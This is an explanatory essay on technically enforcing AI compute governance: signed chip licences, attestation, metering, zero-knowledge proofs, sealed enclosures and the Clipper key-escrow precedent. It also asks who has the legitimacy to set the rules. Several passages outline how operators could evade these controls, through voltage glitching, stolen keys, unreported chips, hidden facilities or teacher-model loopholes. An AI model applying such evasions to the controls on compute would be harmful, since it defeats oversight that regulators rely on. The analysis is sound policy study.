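# What technical enforcement can and cannot settle about legitimate control of AI

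## How does enforcing a rule differ from having the right to make it?

Technical enforcement means building a rule into a device or a protocol, so that breaking it takes skill and effort as well as a decision to disobey. An engine limiter, for example, holds a lorry to a speed limit that its driver could otherwise ignore. Researchers and policymakers now propose similar controls for artificial intelligence, mostly through the specialised chips on which developers train and run large models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, catalogues 20 mechanisms that monitor what chips do, verify claims about it or restrict it, and rates them from currently deployable to speculative. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an extra processor, whose firmware (the low-level software built into a device) could hold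 the chip to a set of rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal to require continuous licensing of the chips that power a defined class of the most advanced models.

These proposals address the old problem that a rule may do little if nobody enforces it, but they leave open who should decide what the device enforces. A chip that works perfectly will enforce a rule whether or not it is fair, and whether a parliament or a thief controls the chip. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce rules for others. The argument over how much of it engineering can supply is older than AI chips, and was part of the disputes over government access to encrypted messages in the 1990s and over blockchains in the 2010s.

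### A chip that needs two signatures

Imagine an AI chip that runs only while it holds an operating licence, a signed permission that expires after three months. Each licence needs signatures from any two of three bodies: a national regulator, an international agency and an association of chip makers. The data centre that owns the chip requests a new licence every three months. If only one body signs, the chip stops when the old licence runs out.

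*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) bases its scheme for governing AI systems on a very similar licence, which specifies the AI model, a computing budget, a time window and a policy. The chip checks the licence without contacting a network, and halts when the budget or the time runs out.

Each signature is made with a digital key, a number (in practice a very long one) that controls a cryptographic operation. Each body has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may know. To sign a licence, the regulator's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and combines it with the private key to produce another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether that signature fits that text. Changing the licence's expiry date by even one day makes the check fail.

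The chip's maker stores the three public keys in it at the factory. When a licence arrives, the chip checks each signature against the stored keys, and runs if at least two are valid and the licence has not expired.

This establishes only that whoever controls two of the three private keys approved this exact text. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the specification that US federal agencies follow, points out that anyone with a working pair of keys can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A verifier therefore needs separate proof of who owns each key, such as a certificate in which a trusted party vouches for the owner. The private keys also have to stay private, because a thief who copies two of them can issue licences that the chip will accept as genuine. NIST also warns that if an outside firm generates the keys for a body, everyone has to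 trust that firm not to sign in the body's name.

Even if all of that is in order and the regulator and the agency really did sign, their signatures don't show that they ought to decide which chips run, that three months is a sensible term, or that the licence conditions do any good. The chip maker put those three public keys in the chip, and the check would work just as well with three others. According to Chandra and colleagues, whoever holds the signing key that the chip trusts is the governance authority, and custody of that key is "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail".

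### Counting who can act and who can block

Two of three is a case of k-of-n approval, in which any k of n keyholders can authorise an action by signing it. A keyholder is whoever controls a secret key that the mechanism accepts. It takes k keyholders to act. If b keyholders refuse, n − b remain, and they cannot act when n − b is less than k. Blocking an action therefore takes at least n − k + 1 keyholders.

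| Arrangement | Keyholders who can act | Keyholders who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 of 12 | 9 | 4 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n + 1, so for a fixed set of keyholders, raising the number needed to approve an action lowers the number needed to block it. A designer who fears reckless approvals will raise k, which lets a smaller group veto an action.

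How much a veto matters depends on what happens when nobody acts. The licences in the example expire, so two bodies can switch the chip off by withholding their signatures. If the designers had instead given the chip a standing permission and required signatures only to amend it, the same two bodies could block amendments but could not stop the chip. The table gives "2" for both designs, although only the first lets two objectors shut down a data centre.

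The count is also misleading if the keyholders don't decide independently. If the chip makers' association depends on the regulator for its income, two-of-three approval may amount to the regulator's approval alone. If one official controls two keys, that official's approval is enough.

Someone also has to decide who the keyholders are. In the chip example, each body has its own key and the chip counts separate signatures. Cryptographers can also split a single private key into shares, so that k of n parties jointly produce one signature without assembling the key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite cryptographers to submit methods for this and related tasks. They say that if a method includes a phase in which the participants agree on who the n parties are, the submission should present that phase separately from the rest of the scheme.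 The reason is modular engineering, but the separation also illustrates that the cryptography starts once somebody has settled who takes part.

The choice between separate signatures and a joint one also matters politically, even though the rule is two-of-three in both cases. A joint signature of this type looks like an ordinary one, so an outsider cannot tell which two bodies signed. Separate signatures leave a record of who signed, which lets the public hold the regulator to account for a licence the agency opposed.

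### Three questions about the same licence

A chip starts after receiving a licence with two valid signatures. An engineer may still object that a well-timed dip in the supply voltage makes the chip skip the signature check. A hospital may object that the licence terms stop it from running a harmless diagnostic model. The government of the country where the data centre is located may ask who gave these three bodies any authority over it.

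The engineer is asking about mechanism integrity, which means that a mechanism does what its specification says, and nothing else, under stated assumptions. Testing and mathematical proof can help answer that question. They cannot address the hospital's complaint, which is about whether the rule is a good one and depends on what the rule does to people. The government's complaint is about who is entitled to set the rule, and the relevant evidence is statutes, treaties, elections and consent.

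Whether a mechanism works, whether its rule is good, and whether anyone had the right to make that rule are separate questions. Suppose the chip maker installs the keys of three of its own subsidiaries, and they enforce a sensible safety limit without a technical fault. The rule is good and the mechanism works, but the company appointed itself. Or suppose an elected parliament names the three bodies by law, and they then use their right to set the limit to adopt a foolish one. Philosophers disagree about how far the right to rule can be separated from the quality of the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that legitimate institutions may be unjust but that just ones are always legitimate, while Philip Pettit holds that even a just order lacks legitimacy if the state imposes it in the wrong way. On Pettit's view, at least,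 a good safety limit would not make the self-appointed company's control legitimate.

The word "legitimacy" has two senses. The sociologist Max Weber used it for a fact about people's beliefs: a regime is legitimate if those who live under it have faith in its authority, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. Many philosophers use it for a right, so a government can issue orders that most people obey and still lack the right to issue them. "Accepted" covers Weber's sense well enough, which leaves "legitimacy" for the right to rule. Obedience requires neither acceptance nor legitimacy. A data centre's operators may renew their licence because no other chip is on sale, without believing anything about the bodies that sign it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* opens its discussion of who sets the rules with the problem of getting governed chips adopted, and suggests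 subsidised pilots in health systems and other public services. It also argues that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several. These are reasons why states and companies might go along with a scheme, but showing that anyone had the right to impose it would need a different argument.

Chandra and colleagues try to build such an argument into the licensing mechanism by giving the people an AI system affects control over its licence. Verified individuals contribute a special currency for or against letting the system run. To stop the rich from buying the result, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 each produce (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100, while a single objector who gives 36 produces 6² = 36. The supporters therefore lead by 64, even though they contributed only 20 in total. The system gets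 its licence if the supporters' 100 meets a preset quorum, their lead exceeds a preset margin, and the system is within its certified safety limits.

The scheme is a real attempt to make the keyholder answer to somebody, but the three questions remain separate within it. The chip can supply remote attestation, a signed report of what it ran and how much computing that took. Chandra and colleagues say that no such report can show whether the result was harmful, so they also need an audit or a court-like process. The safety limits and the list of people who may contribute come from outside the scheme, and "community standing to authorize" is among the conditions that must already hold before the scheme suits a given AI system. The company that deploys the system also commits to the quorum and the margins before anyone contributes, so the party under control helps set how much opposition it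 takes to stop it. A regulator could make that choice instead, but its right to do so would then need defending.

### What "code is law" claims

The slogan "code is law" seems at first to deny that enforcing a rule differs from having the right to make it. It comes from Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor who argued in the late 1990s that software and hardware regulate behaviour much as statutes do. His main example in an essay on the increasing regulation of cyberspace (Lessig, 2000) is TCP/IP, the basic protocols that move data across the internet. Those protocols don't record what the data contains or who sent it in real life, so governments find it hard to control what people say online. That freedom came from the protocols' design rather than from a legislature, and a different design could remove it.

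Lessig's second example is closer to the licensed chip. A website that admits only adults could use a certificate that proves a visitor's age and nothing more, or one that reveals the visitor's name, address, citizenship and profession every time. Both enforce the same age limit, but only the first protects privacy, and which one people get depends on the engineers and the incentives they face. In the same way, a chip could prove to an inspector only that it holds a valid licence, or it could report everything its owner runs, and the licensing rule does not settle which it does.

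None of this implies that whoever writes the code has a right to regulate by it. Lessig argues that because people choose what the code does, the public has to decide whether to take part in that choice or leave it to the coders. He wants constitutional values to check the products of the market as they check Congress. This is nearly the reverse of what the slogan seems to suggest, that the law approves anything the code permits. An earlier magazine column, *The Code Is the Law* (Lessig, 1999), treats it as settled that the technology industry's software regulates. The open questions were whether it does so in public view and whether it serves values that people hold to be fundamental. In the column, Lessig asks companies to publish their regulations "so the regulated can choose". Publication would help the data centre in the example to see what it was submitting to, but would help it less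 in choosing if every chip on the market came with the same three keys.

### Making rules and enforcing them

In *The blockchain paradox*, Vili Lehdonvirta (2016) of the Oxford Internet Institute draws a sharp distinction between enforcing a rule and having the right to make it, using blockchains as the case. A blockchain is a shared ledger that a network of computers maintains with no central operator. Bitcoin, the digital currency, was the first to become widely known, and the technology's admirers hoped it would remove the need for rulers. Lehdonvirta begins with why people want an enforcer. Two strangers who trade at a distance each do better by cheating, so without some outside force they may not trade at all. States and banks supply that force by upholding contracts and keeping reliable ledgers, but this role gives them power over the people they serve. Banks can charge exorbitant fees,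 and states can freeze assets without good cause or enforce contracts unfairly.

Lehdonvirta describes two main ways societies have kept enforcers in check. One is to let customers switch to a competitor, which works for banks but poorly for states, because leaving one's country is so hard. The other is to make the enforcer answer to its members. The banks that use the payment-messaging network SWIFT, for example, own it and elect its board. Blockchains seemed to offer a third way, because the whole network applies the rules mechanically, leaving no enforcer to abuse its position.

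Lehdonvirta replies that making rules and enforcing them are separate jobs. Legislatures make laws that state officials enforce, and SWIFT's board makes rules for its network that a central computer system enforces. Bitcoin's computers enforce rules written first by its pseudonymous founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, and then by a core team of developers, who were strongly influenced by a handful of people who head the large pools of computing power behind the ledger. Impartial enforcement gives users little reassurance if somebody else can change the rules.

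The same holds for AI chips, where the usual checks may be weaker. Ansari notes that hardware controls are feasible only while chip manufacturing stays concentrated among a few manufacturers. That concentration also leaves a dissatisfied data centre operator with no competitor to turn to, so accountability would have to be the main check.

Lehdonvirta goes on from this distinction to a bolder claim, the "governance paradox". He argues that any blockchain needs a trustworthy way of making its rules, but once it has one, its users already trust somebody and might as well let a conventional central party enforce the rules too. In his words, "once you master it, you no longer need it". Two projects of the time seemed to support this. R3, a company building ledgers for banks, had enrolled a consortium of banks to guide it, and its design included services that looked much like trusted enforcers.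 RSCoin, a currency designed for a central bank to govern, relied on trusted parties throughout.

Lehdonvirta calls the paradox a provocation and asks readers to find the error in it. The weak step is the assumption that a body trusted to make rules can also be trusted to enforce them. A parliament can write a fair tax code and still employ a corrupt inspector. Rule-making tends to be occasional and public, whereas enforcement happens every day, case by case, and often out of sight. The abuses the essay lists, such as frozen assets and unfairly enforced contracts, can all happen under excellent rules. A defender of the paradox can answer that a well-governed body would supervise its enforcer and dismiss a bad one, but it could do so only if it discovered the abuse in time. Whether supervision or technical enforcement prevents abuse more cheaply and reliably is a practical question with different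 answers in different places, so the paradox does not hold as a general proof.

It does hold with some force against the chip in the example, where the regulator and the agency sign every licence. They can renew a favourite's licence and let a rival's lapse, and every signature will still be valid. The mechanism constrains the data centres but not the keyholders' discretion, so a data centre that distrusts the keyholders gains nothing from it.

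With a small design change, the bodies could instead sign one general rule, such as allowing any chip to run at a declared site within a stated computing budget, and each chip could apply that rule by itself. The keyholders would then act more like a legislature. To harm one company, they would have to rewrite the rule for everyone or add an exception, which others could read if the rule is public. The enforcement technology here protects data centres from being singled out, which could still happen if they relied only on a trusted rule-maker. But this protection fails if someone can defeat the chip's signature check, or if the manufacturer can quietly load new firmware that requires only one signature.

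## What can cryptography and secure hardware guarantee about AI use?

A regulator needs evidence to tell whether a chip's signature check still works or whether someone has replaced its firmware, and the chip may be thousands of miles away in someone else's building. Engineers have proposed four main ways to provide this evidence or make it unnecessary: signed reports about a chip's software, licences that expire, mathematical proofs about a computation, and tamper-resistant enclosures. Each offers a precise guarantee if certain assumptions hold, and many of those assumptions are about people and companies.

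### Checking a chip's software from a distance

Remote attestation begins before a program runs, when the chip computes a short fingerprint of the program's code, just as the signer of a licence does with the licence text. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a private key unique to that device. The regulator usually sends a new random number for the chip to sign as well, so that the owner can't resubmit an old report. The regulator's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected value for the approved program.

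The code that takes the measurement could itself be corrupt, so something has to measure that code first. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, gives an example. Code in the device's permanent memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before starting it. Nothing in the device measures the code in permanent memory, so the regulator relies on a statement about it from an "endorser", typically the manufacturer.

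The guarantee is a conditional. If the device key is secret, the firmware is correct and the enclosure is intact, then a valid report implies that this software ran on this device. With K, F and E for the three premises, V for a valid report and R for the software having run, it reads:

(K and F and E) → (V → R)

The arrows hold mathematically, provided that nobody can forge a signature or construct two programs with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers have not proved either assumption, but decades of failed attacks on the best methods give them good reason to believe both. Mathematics cannot establish whether K, F and E are true. If a thief has copied the device key, the conditional still holds, but a valid report is useless as evidence because the thief can produce one on any computer.

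| Premise | Who has to get it right | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The device key is secret | The manufacturer that installs it | A forger signs reports for software that never ran |
| The firmware is correct | The company that signs it, and any auditor who reviews it | The chip reports one program and runs another |
| The enclosure is intact | The builder, the shipper and any inspectors | The owner reads the key or alters the chip's signals |
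| The expected value is right | Whoever publishes the fingerprints of approved software | The check passes software that nobody should have approved |

The regulator needs the last premise to get from "this software ran" to "approved software ran". In the IETF's scheme, the manufacturer typically supplies the expected values too, and an administrator sets the policy for judging reports. The scheme allows a single company to vouch for the hardware, define what counts as good software and judge the result. A regulator who distrusts that company would learn little from a valid report.

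### Adding up a training run

Attestation can be used to show that a training run stayed under a limit on computing. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Ansari notes that regulators currently rely on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which each chip has a meter that counts its operations, and signs the count with its own key. If 20,000 chips each report 4 × 10²⁰ operations, the run took 8 × 10²⁴, which is under the limit.

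The signatures show that each count came from the chip it is attributed to, but not that these 20,000 chips were the only ones involved. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could leave some chips out of the report or split the run between data centres, so the regulator also needs evidence of how the chips were connected.

Even that would not reveal an undeclared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training comes to need less computing, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power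 roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Better attestation does not help, since a hidden chip sends no reports. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence of computing use when two sides have no processor they both trust, but it also leaves undeclared computing out of scope.

The meters are also a weak point for now. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. They might be adequate for a cooperative company, but Ansari rates them the weakest of three metering designs against an owner who wants to cheat.

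### Licences that run out

Unlike attestation, which reports what a chip has done, licensing can limit what it does next. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an influential early case for licensing AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). CNAS proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current licence. The licence would be a "periodically renewed license key from the manufacturer (or a regulator)". If somebody smuggled the chip to a banned buyer, the issuer could refuse to renew the licence.

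CNAS argued that much of the technology the idea required was already on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and that leading firms might achieve adequate security in as little as 18 months, or at most four years. It said international agreements could then avoid the slow and complex structures of bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But it warned that manufacturers had not designed the existing technology to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Its follow-up paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), repeated the warning and suggested that the US government reward manufacturers by exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions.

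O'Gara and colleagues describe a licensing system with three parts. The licence states how much work the chip may do, a meter counts that work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance is used up. The issuer's signature prevents forgery. A number that rises with each new licence stops the owner from reusing an old one, and a device number stops the owner from using one licence on many chips. A commercial form of the idea already exists, as Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

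This scheme guarantees that a chip will do no more than the licensed amount of work before it needs a new licence, provided that only the issuer can use the signing key, the chip permanently stores the right public key, the meter is accurate and nobody can bypass the throttle. To cap a training run, a regulator could give a group of chips licences for 8 × 10²⁴ operations in total. But the cap applies to the chips, not the AI model, so when the licences run out, the developer can save the partly trained model and continue after the next renewal, or move it to other licensed chips. To prevent that, the regulator would have to know which model each chip was working on.

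A single security module also gives attackers a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of tiny security circuits scattered across each chip instead. Each circuit controls some small but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the circuit's allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
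2. The circuit generates a random number and sends it out to the licence issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The issuer signs a licence that is valid for that number only.
4. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the circuit stops again.

The chip needs permission to keep running because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that its owner has hidden and disconnected. Each circuit would take fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100. A well-timed dip in voltage might defeat one signature check, but an attacker would have to defeat thousands without damaging the logic next to them. The main design also stores only public keys on the chip, so the chip holds no secret to steal.

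Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for the protections that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. The main design would not need all of them, because some exist to hide secret keys and its circuits would hold none. It would still need room for detectors of voltage attacks. Ansari also notes that nobody has yet made such a chip or tested one against a physical attack.

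Petrie's list of threats includes two that no number of circuits can stop. The issuer's private keys could be stolen, or every copy of them could be destroyed, which would permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, but says in a footnote that how they decide is "out of scope". O'Gara and colleagues likewise call issuing licences "primarily a policy question, not a technical question".

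### Proving a result without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier does not have to trust the chip at all. One party, the prover, convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information that makes it true. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the secrets are the training data and the finished model, and the statement is that a particular training program turned the one into the other. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies the idea to a method that builds models out of decision trees, defines such a proof by three properties:

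- **Completeness.** An honest prover can always produce a valid proof.
- **Soundness.** Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the program derives from it.
- **Zero knowledge.** The proof reveals nothing about either beyond the prover's commitments to them.

A commitment is the cryptographic equivalent of a sealed envelope. The prover publishes it at the start, and can't change the contents afterwards.

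A proof of this kind could establish that a model came from a run below the computing limit. If the program takes 10,000 steps of known size, a regulator can multiply the number of steps by the computing each one needs to get the total. The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days, and each step of training a large language model involves far more computation. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, training is harder to prove than a model's individual answers because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the state left by earlier ones, and it often involves randomness.

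Liang and colleagues make the problem manageable by having the developer prove something weaker. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the range of scores that will pass. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and proves its score. Generating the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking them took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations inside the model, which the researchers measured separately. The largest language models are many times bigger than the ones tested.

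An accepted proof implies that the committed model, or strictly a copy with its numbers rounded to integers, gets the stated score on the given texts. It does not show how much computation the training took, so it cannot help enforce the limit on training computation. It could show that a secret model refuses dangerous requests from a list that its developer had never seen.

The method of Liang and colleagues does not rely on trusting the manufacturer or the firmware, which is a real gain for a regulator who trusts neither. It does assume that the auditor follows the procedure and truthfully reports whether the proof passed, although it protects the model from an auditor who tries to learn its contents. The auditor also decides what to measure. A fairness test, for instance, compares the model's errors on two sets of texts, and the result depends on which sets the auditor picks. Somebody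 also has to check that the model the developer sells is the one the proof covers.

### Sealing the chip

Attestation and licensing both depend on keeping the owner from tampering with the hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two kinds of protective enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible signs if someone has opened it, like the seals that inspectors put on nuclear materials. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts automatically. For example, sensors might monitor the electrical resistance of a fine wire mesh in its walls. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes the resistance and triggers the response. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the response erases the private key that the chip uses to sign its reports, so the chip can no longer sign them after a break-in. Designers could also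 have the enclosure destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it.

If inspectors visit and can recognise a broken seal, a tamper-evident enclosure lets them discover tampering with a large number of chips. Petrie and Aarne consider that sufficient for claims about past training. A promise about next year's training needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because a government that has decided to break an agreement openly will not care about leaving evidence. If the sensors detect every intrusion in time, the government's chips will either operate within the rules or stop working.

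Secure enclosures have protected small cryptographic devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model was broken. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

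AI chips are harder to seal than those devices. Each can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without creating an opening for an attacker. O'Gara and colleagues point out that false alarms are another difficulty. If each chip raised one every ten years, a group of 20,000 would have five or six a day, and in the strictest design each false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

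### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms uses a four-step scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already have working versions, and "near-term" ones need more engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers ideas with no clear path to a working version.

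| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation built on existing commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that can withstand a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-resistant computing meters on chips | Requires R&D |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Hardware-enforced licences and off-switches | Requires R&D |
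| Enclosure with a built-in rule-checking processor | Requires R&D |
| Training that starts only after several parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are the least mature. A national regulator can learn a lot from cloud companies' records and customer identity checks, because it has legal power over those companies. Rival states have no such power over each other, so they need evidence that is reliable even if the other side tries to cheat. Physical inspection is an exception, since it suits treaties well and is available now. Ansari estimates that on-chip mechanisms will take six to eight years or more, based on CNAS's estimate of development time plus another four years for the new chips to spread. The maturity ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, and secret or commercial projects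 may be further along.

The security record of existing products is also a reason for caution. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, in which researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses. In 2025, researchers defeated trusted hardware already in commercial use.

Ansari responds that security need not be perfect. It only has to make cheating more expensive than complying for companies, and give states that cheat a good chance of getting caught. Opening and rewiring chips one at a time is too slow for a state with thousands to convert. That argument is reasonable for off-switches, where the attacker has to defeat every chip, but weaker for attestation. A key taken from one chip is easy to copy, and other machines can sign reports with it until the regulator notices that one chip seems to be in many places. Ansari regards a flaw inserted during design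 or manufacturing as a more serious threat from states, since it would affect an entire production run. Buyers would then have to rely on the manufacturer's honesty and competence, and on auditors who take sample chips apart.

### Writing the rule that the machine enforces

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro make the most ambitious claims for enforcement technology in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They propose "provably compliant hardware", which would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that it met a formal specification. Such a chip would not depend on anyone's fear of punishment, they argue, since "it is provably physically impossible for the system to violate the contract". They reason that finding a proof can be very hard but checking one is easy. A checker of about 300 lines of code can verify proofs in all of mainstream mathematics,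 and even a superintelligent AI cannot prove something false. People could therefore run code written by an AI they distrusted, as long as they trusted the checker.

"Provably physically impossible" is an overstatement, because a proof applies only to a mathematical description of the chip. If the description leaves out what happens when the supply voltage drops at a particular moment, an attacker can defeat the chip's security without contradicting the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the necessary descriptions don't exist yet. Their list of unsolved problems includes a rigorous framework for hardware and formal models of tamper detection.

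Even with a better description of the chip, a proof would show only that a system conforms to a written specification, and someone has to write that specification. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. AI has made rapid progress on the code and the proofs. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI could produce verified code for 82% of test problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. As that work gets easier, more of what can go wrong will come from mistakes in the specification or disagreements about it.

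Some specifications are easy to agree on, such as that nobody may enter a computer system without valid credentials. A limit on training is harder to specify, and Ansari describes a way around it. A developer trains a large "teacher" model above the limit and never releases it, then uses it to train a smaller model that stays below the limit and is sold. If the rule counts only the final training of models on the market, every meter reading and every proof for the smaller model can be correct even though the teacher exceeded the limit. Closing the loophole would require counting the teacher's computing too, and somebody would have to decide how to divide it when one teacher has trained ten models, a decision that more accurate meters could not settle.

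Training data raises the same problem. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. If the verifier accepts the proof, the developer almost certainly used only permitted data, stayed within the quotas and skipped none of the steps, up to small rounding errors. The list of permitted data is an input to the proof, so a copyright holder and an AI company could accept the same proof and still disagree completely about what belongs on the list.

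Tegmark and Omohundro say that safety standards would be "agreed upon by society", and compare them to the rules a drug company must satisfy before it can sell a medicine. They also propose "meta-contracts", rules built into secure hardware that control how other rules change, for instance by setting a voting procedure. A meta-contract can prevent anyone from changing those rules without a vote, but somebody still has to choose who votes and what majority they need. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "enormous work in the social design of contracts is necessary", and that no technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can take over its own government.

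Writing rules formally does help the people who live under them. An exact published rule makes favouritism harder, as does a single general rule for every chip, and attestation can help show that the chip enforces that text and no other. Petrie and Aarne want their design to be open source so that outsiders can check it for hidden means of surveillance or control. Their chips would accept a new rule only if enough "pre-specified stakeholders" approved it, and an update could change the conditions for approving later updates. The people who draw up the first list of stakeholders would therefore influence every rule that followed.

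## What did the disputes over key escrow settle?

In April 1993 the US government presented the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let investigators with a wiretap order listen. In February 1994 the government named two of its own agencies to hold the keys. The scheme became the best-known case of key escrow, the practice of storing copies of decryption keys with a third party so that an authorised body can later read the data. Its designers guarded the keys with great care, but nearly everyone outside the government who commented on the plan opposed it. A similar argument, over encrypted backups on Apple's iCloud service, is now before a British tribunal.

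### How the Clipper chip worked

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, reviewed the chip's secret design for the government, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes a device that plugged into a telephone between the handset and the base. When a caller pressed a button, the devices at both ends agreed on a new secret 80-bit number, the session key, and used it to encrypt both sides of the conversation. The encryption method, Skipjack, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Its keys were 24 bits longer than those of the existing federal standard, so an eavesdropper would have about 17 million times as many possible keys to try.

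Each chip also stored a permanent 80-bit key of its own and a "family key" that all the chips shared. At the start of a call it sent out a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. With S for the session key, U for the chip's own key, F for the family key and E for encryption, the field was:

E<sub>F</sub>( E<sub>U</sub>(S), chip number, check value )

The field contained the 80-bit encrypted session key, the chip's 32-bit number, and a 16-bit check value that guarded against tampering. Investigators with the family key could remove the outer layer and see which chip had sent the field. They then needed U to remove the inner layer and get the session key.

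The government kept a copy of every U in two parts. A computer generated a random 80-bit number as one part and combined it with U to produce the other. The combining operation, exclusive-or, compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. With a four-bit key of 1011 and a random part of 0110, the other part is 1101, and combining 0110 with 1101 gives back 1011. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the key, because each of the 16 possible keys would go with a different second part, and all 16 are equally likely. Likewise, a thief who had only one of the 80-bit parts would learn nothing about U.

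NIST stored one part of each key, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division stored the other. Officers from both agencies had to be present while technicians programmed the chips in a guarded room. If one agency's only officer stepped out, everyone had to leave, and unlocking the door again required officers from both agencies.

### From a wiretap order to a decrypted call

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994) set the legal conditions for releasing the two parts. Together with the technical steps that Denning and Smid describe, a federal criminal wiretap would go as follows:

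1. A court authorises the wiretap, and the telephone company gives investigators access to the line.
2. If the calls are encrypted, a special processor removes the outer layer of the access field and displays the chip's number.
3. The investigating agency sends a certificate to both keyholders. It identifies the agency, the legal authorisation and the date that authorisation ends, and gives the numbers of the chip and of the processor that will decrypt the calls.
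4. A lawyer from the US Attorney's Office supervising the investigation confirms the certificate in writing, "as soon thereafter as practicable".
5. Each keyholder releases its part. Officers carry the disks to the monitoring site, where the processor combines the parts and decrypts the calls.
6. By the end of the surveillance, the agency has to give up its ability to decrypt and may not keep the parts.

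The wiretap order expired on a set date, but the chip's key, U, still worked after that. It would unlock every call the chip ever made, including old ones that somebody had recorded. In the first version of the system, an agent was supposed to erase U from the processor and send the keyholders a confirmation. Until the engineers automated this step, as they planned to, the time limit on a wiretap depended on officials following instructions and on the Justice Department checking that they had.

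The procedures also stated that they created no rights for the people under surveillance. If officials broke the procedures, a defendant could not use the breach to keep otherwise lawful evidence out of court.

### What splitting the keys achieved

This was a two-of-two form of k-of-n approval, and it protected well against one official or agency acting alone. A corrupt employee at NIST could steal only numbers that were useless on their own. Abuse would have required people in two departments to cooperate and get past the logs that both agencies kept.

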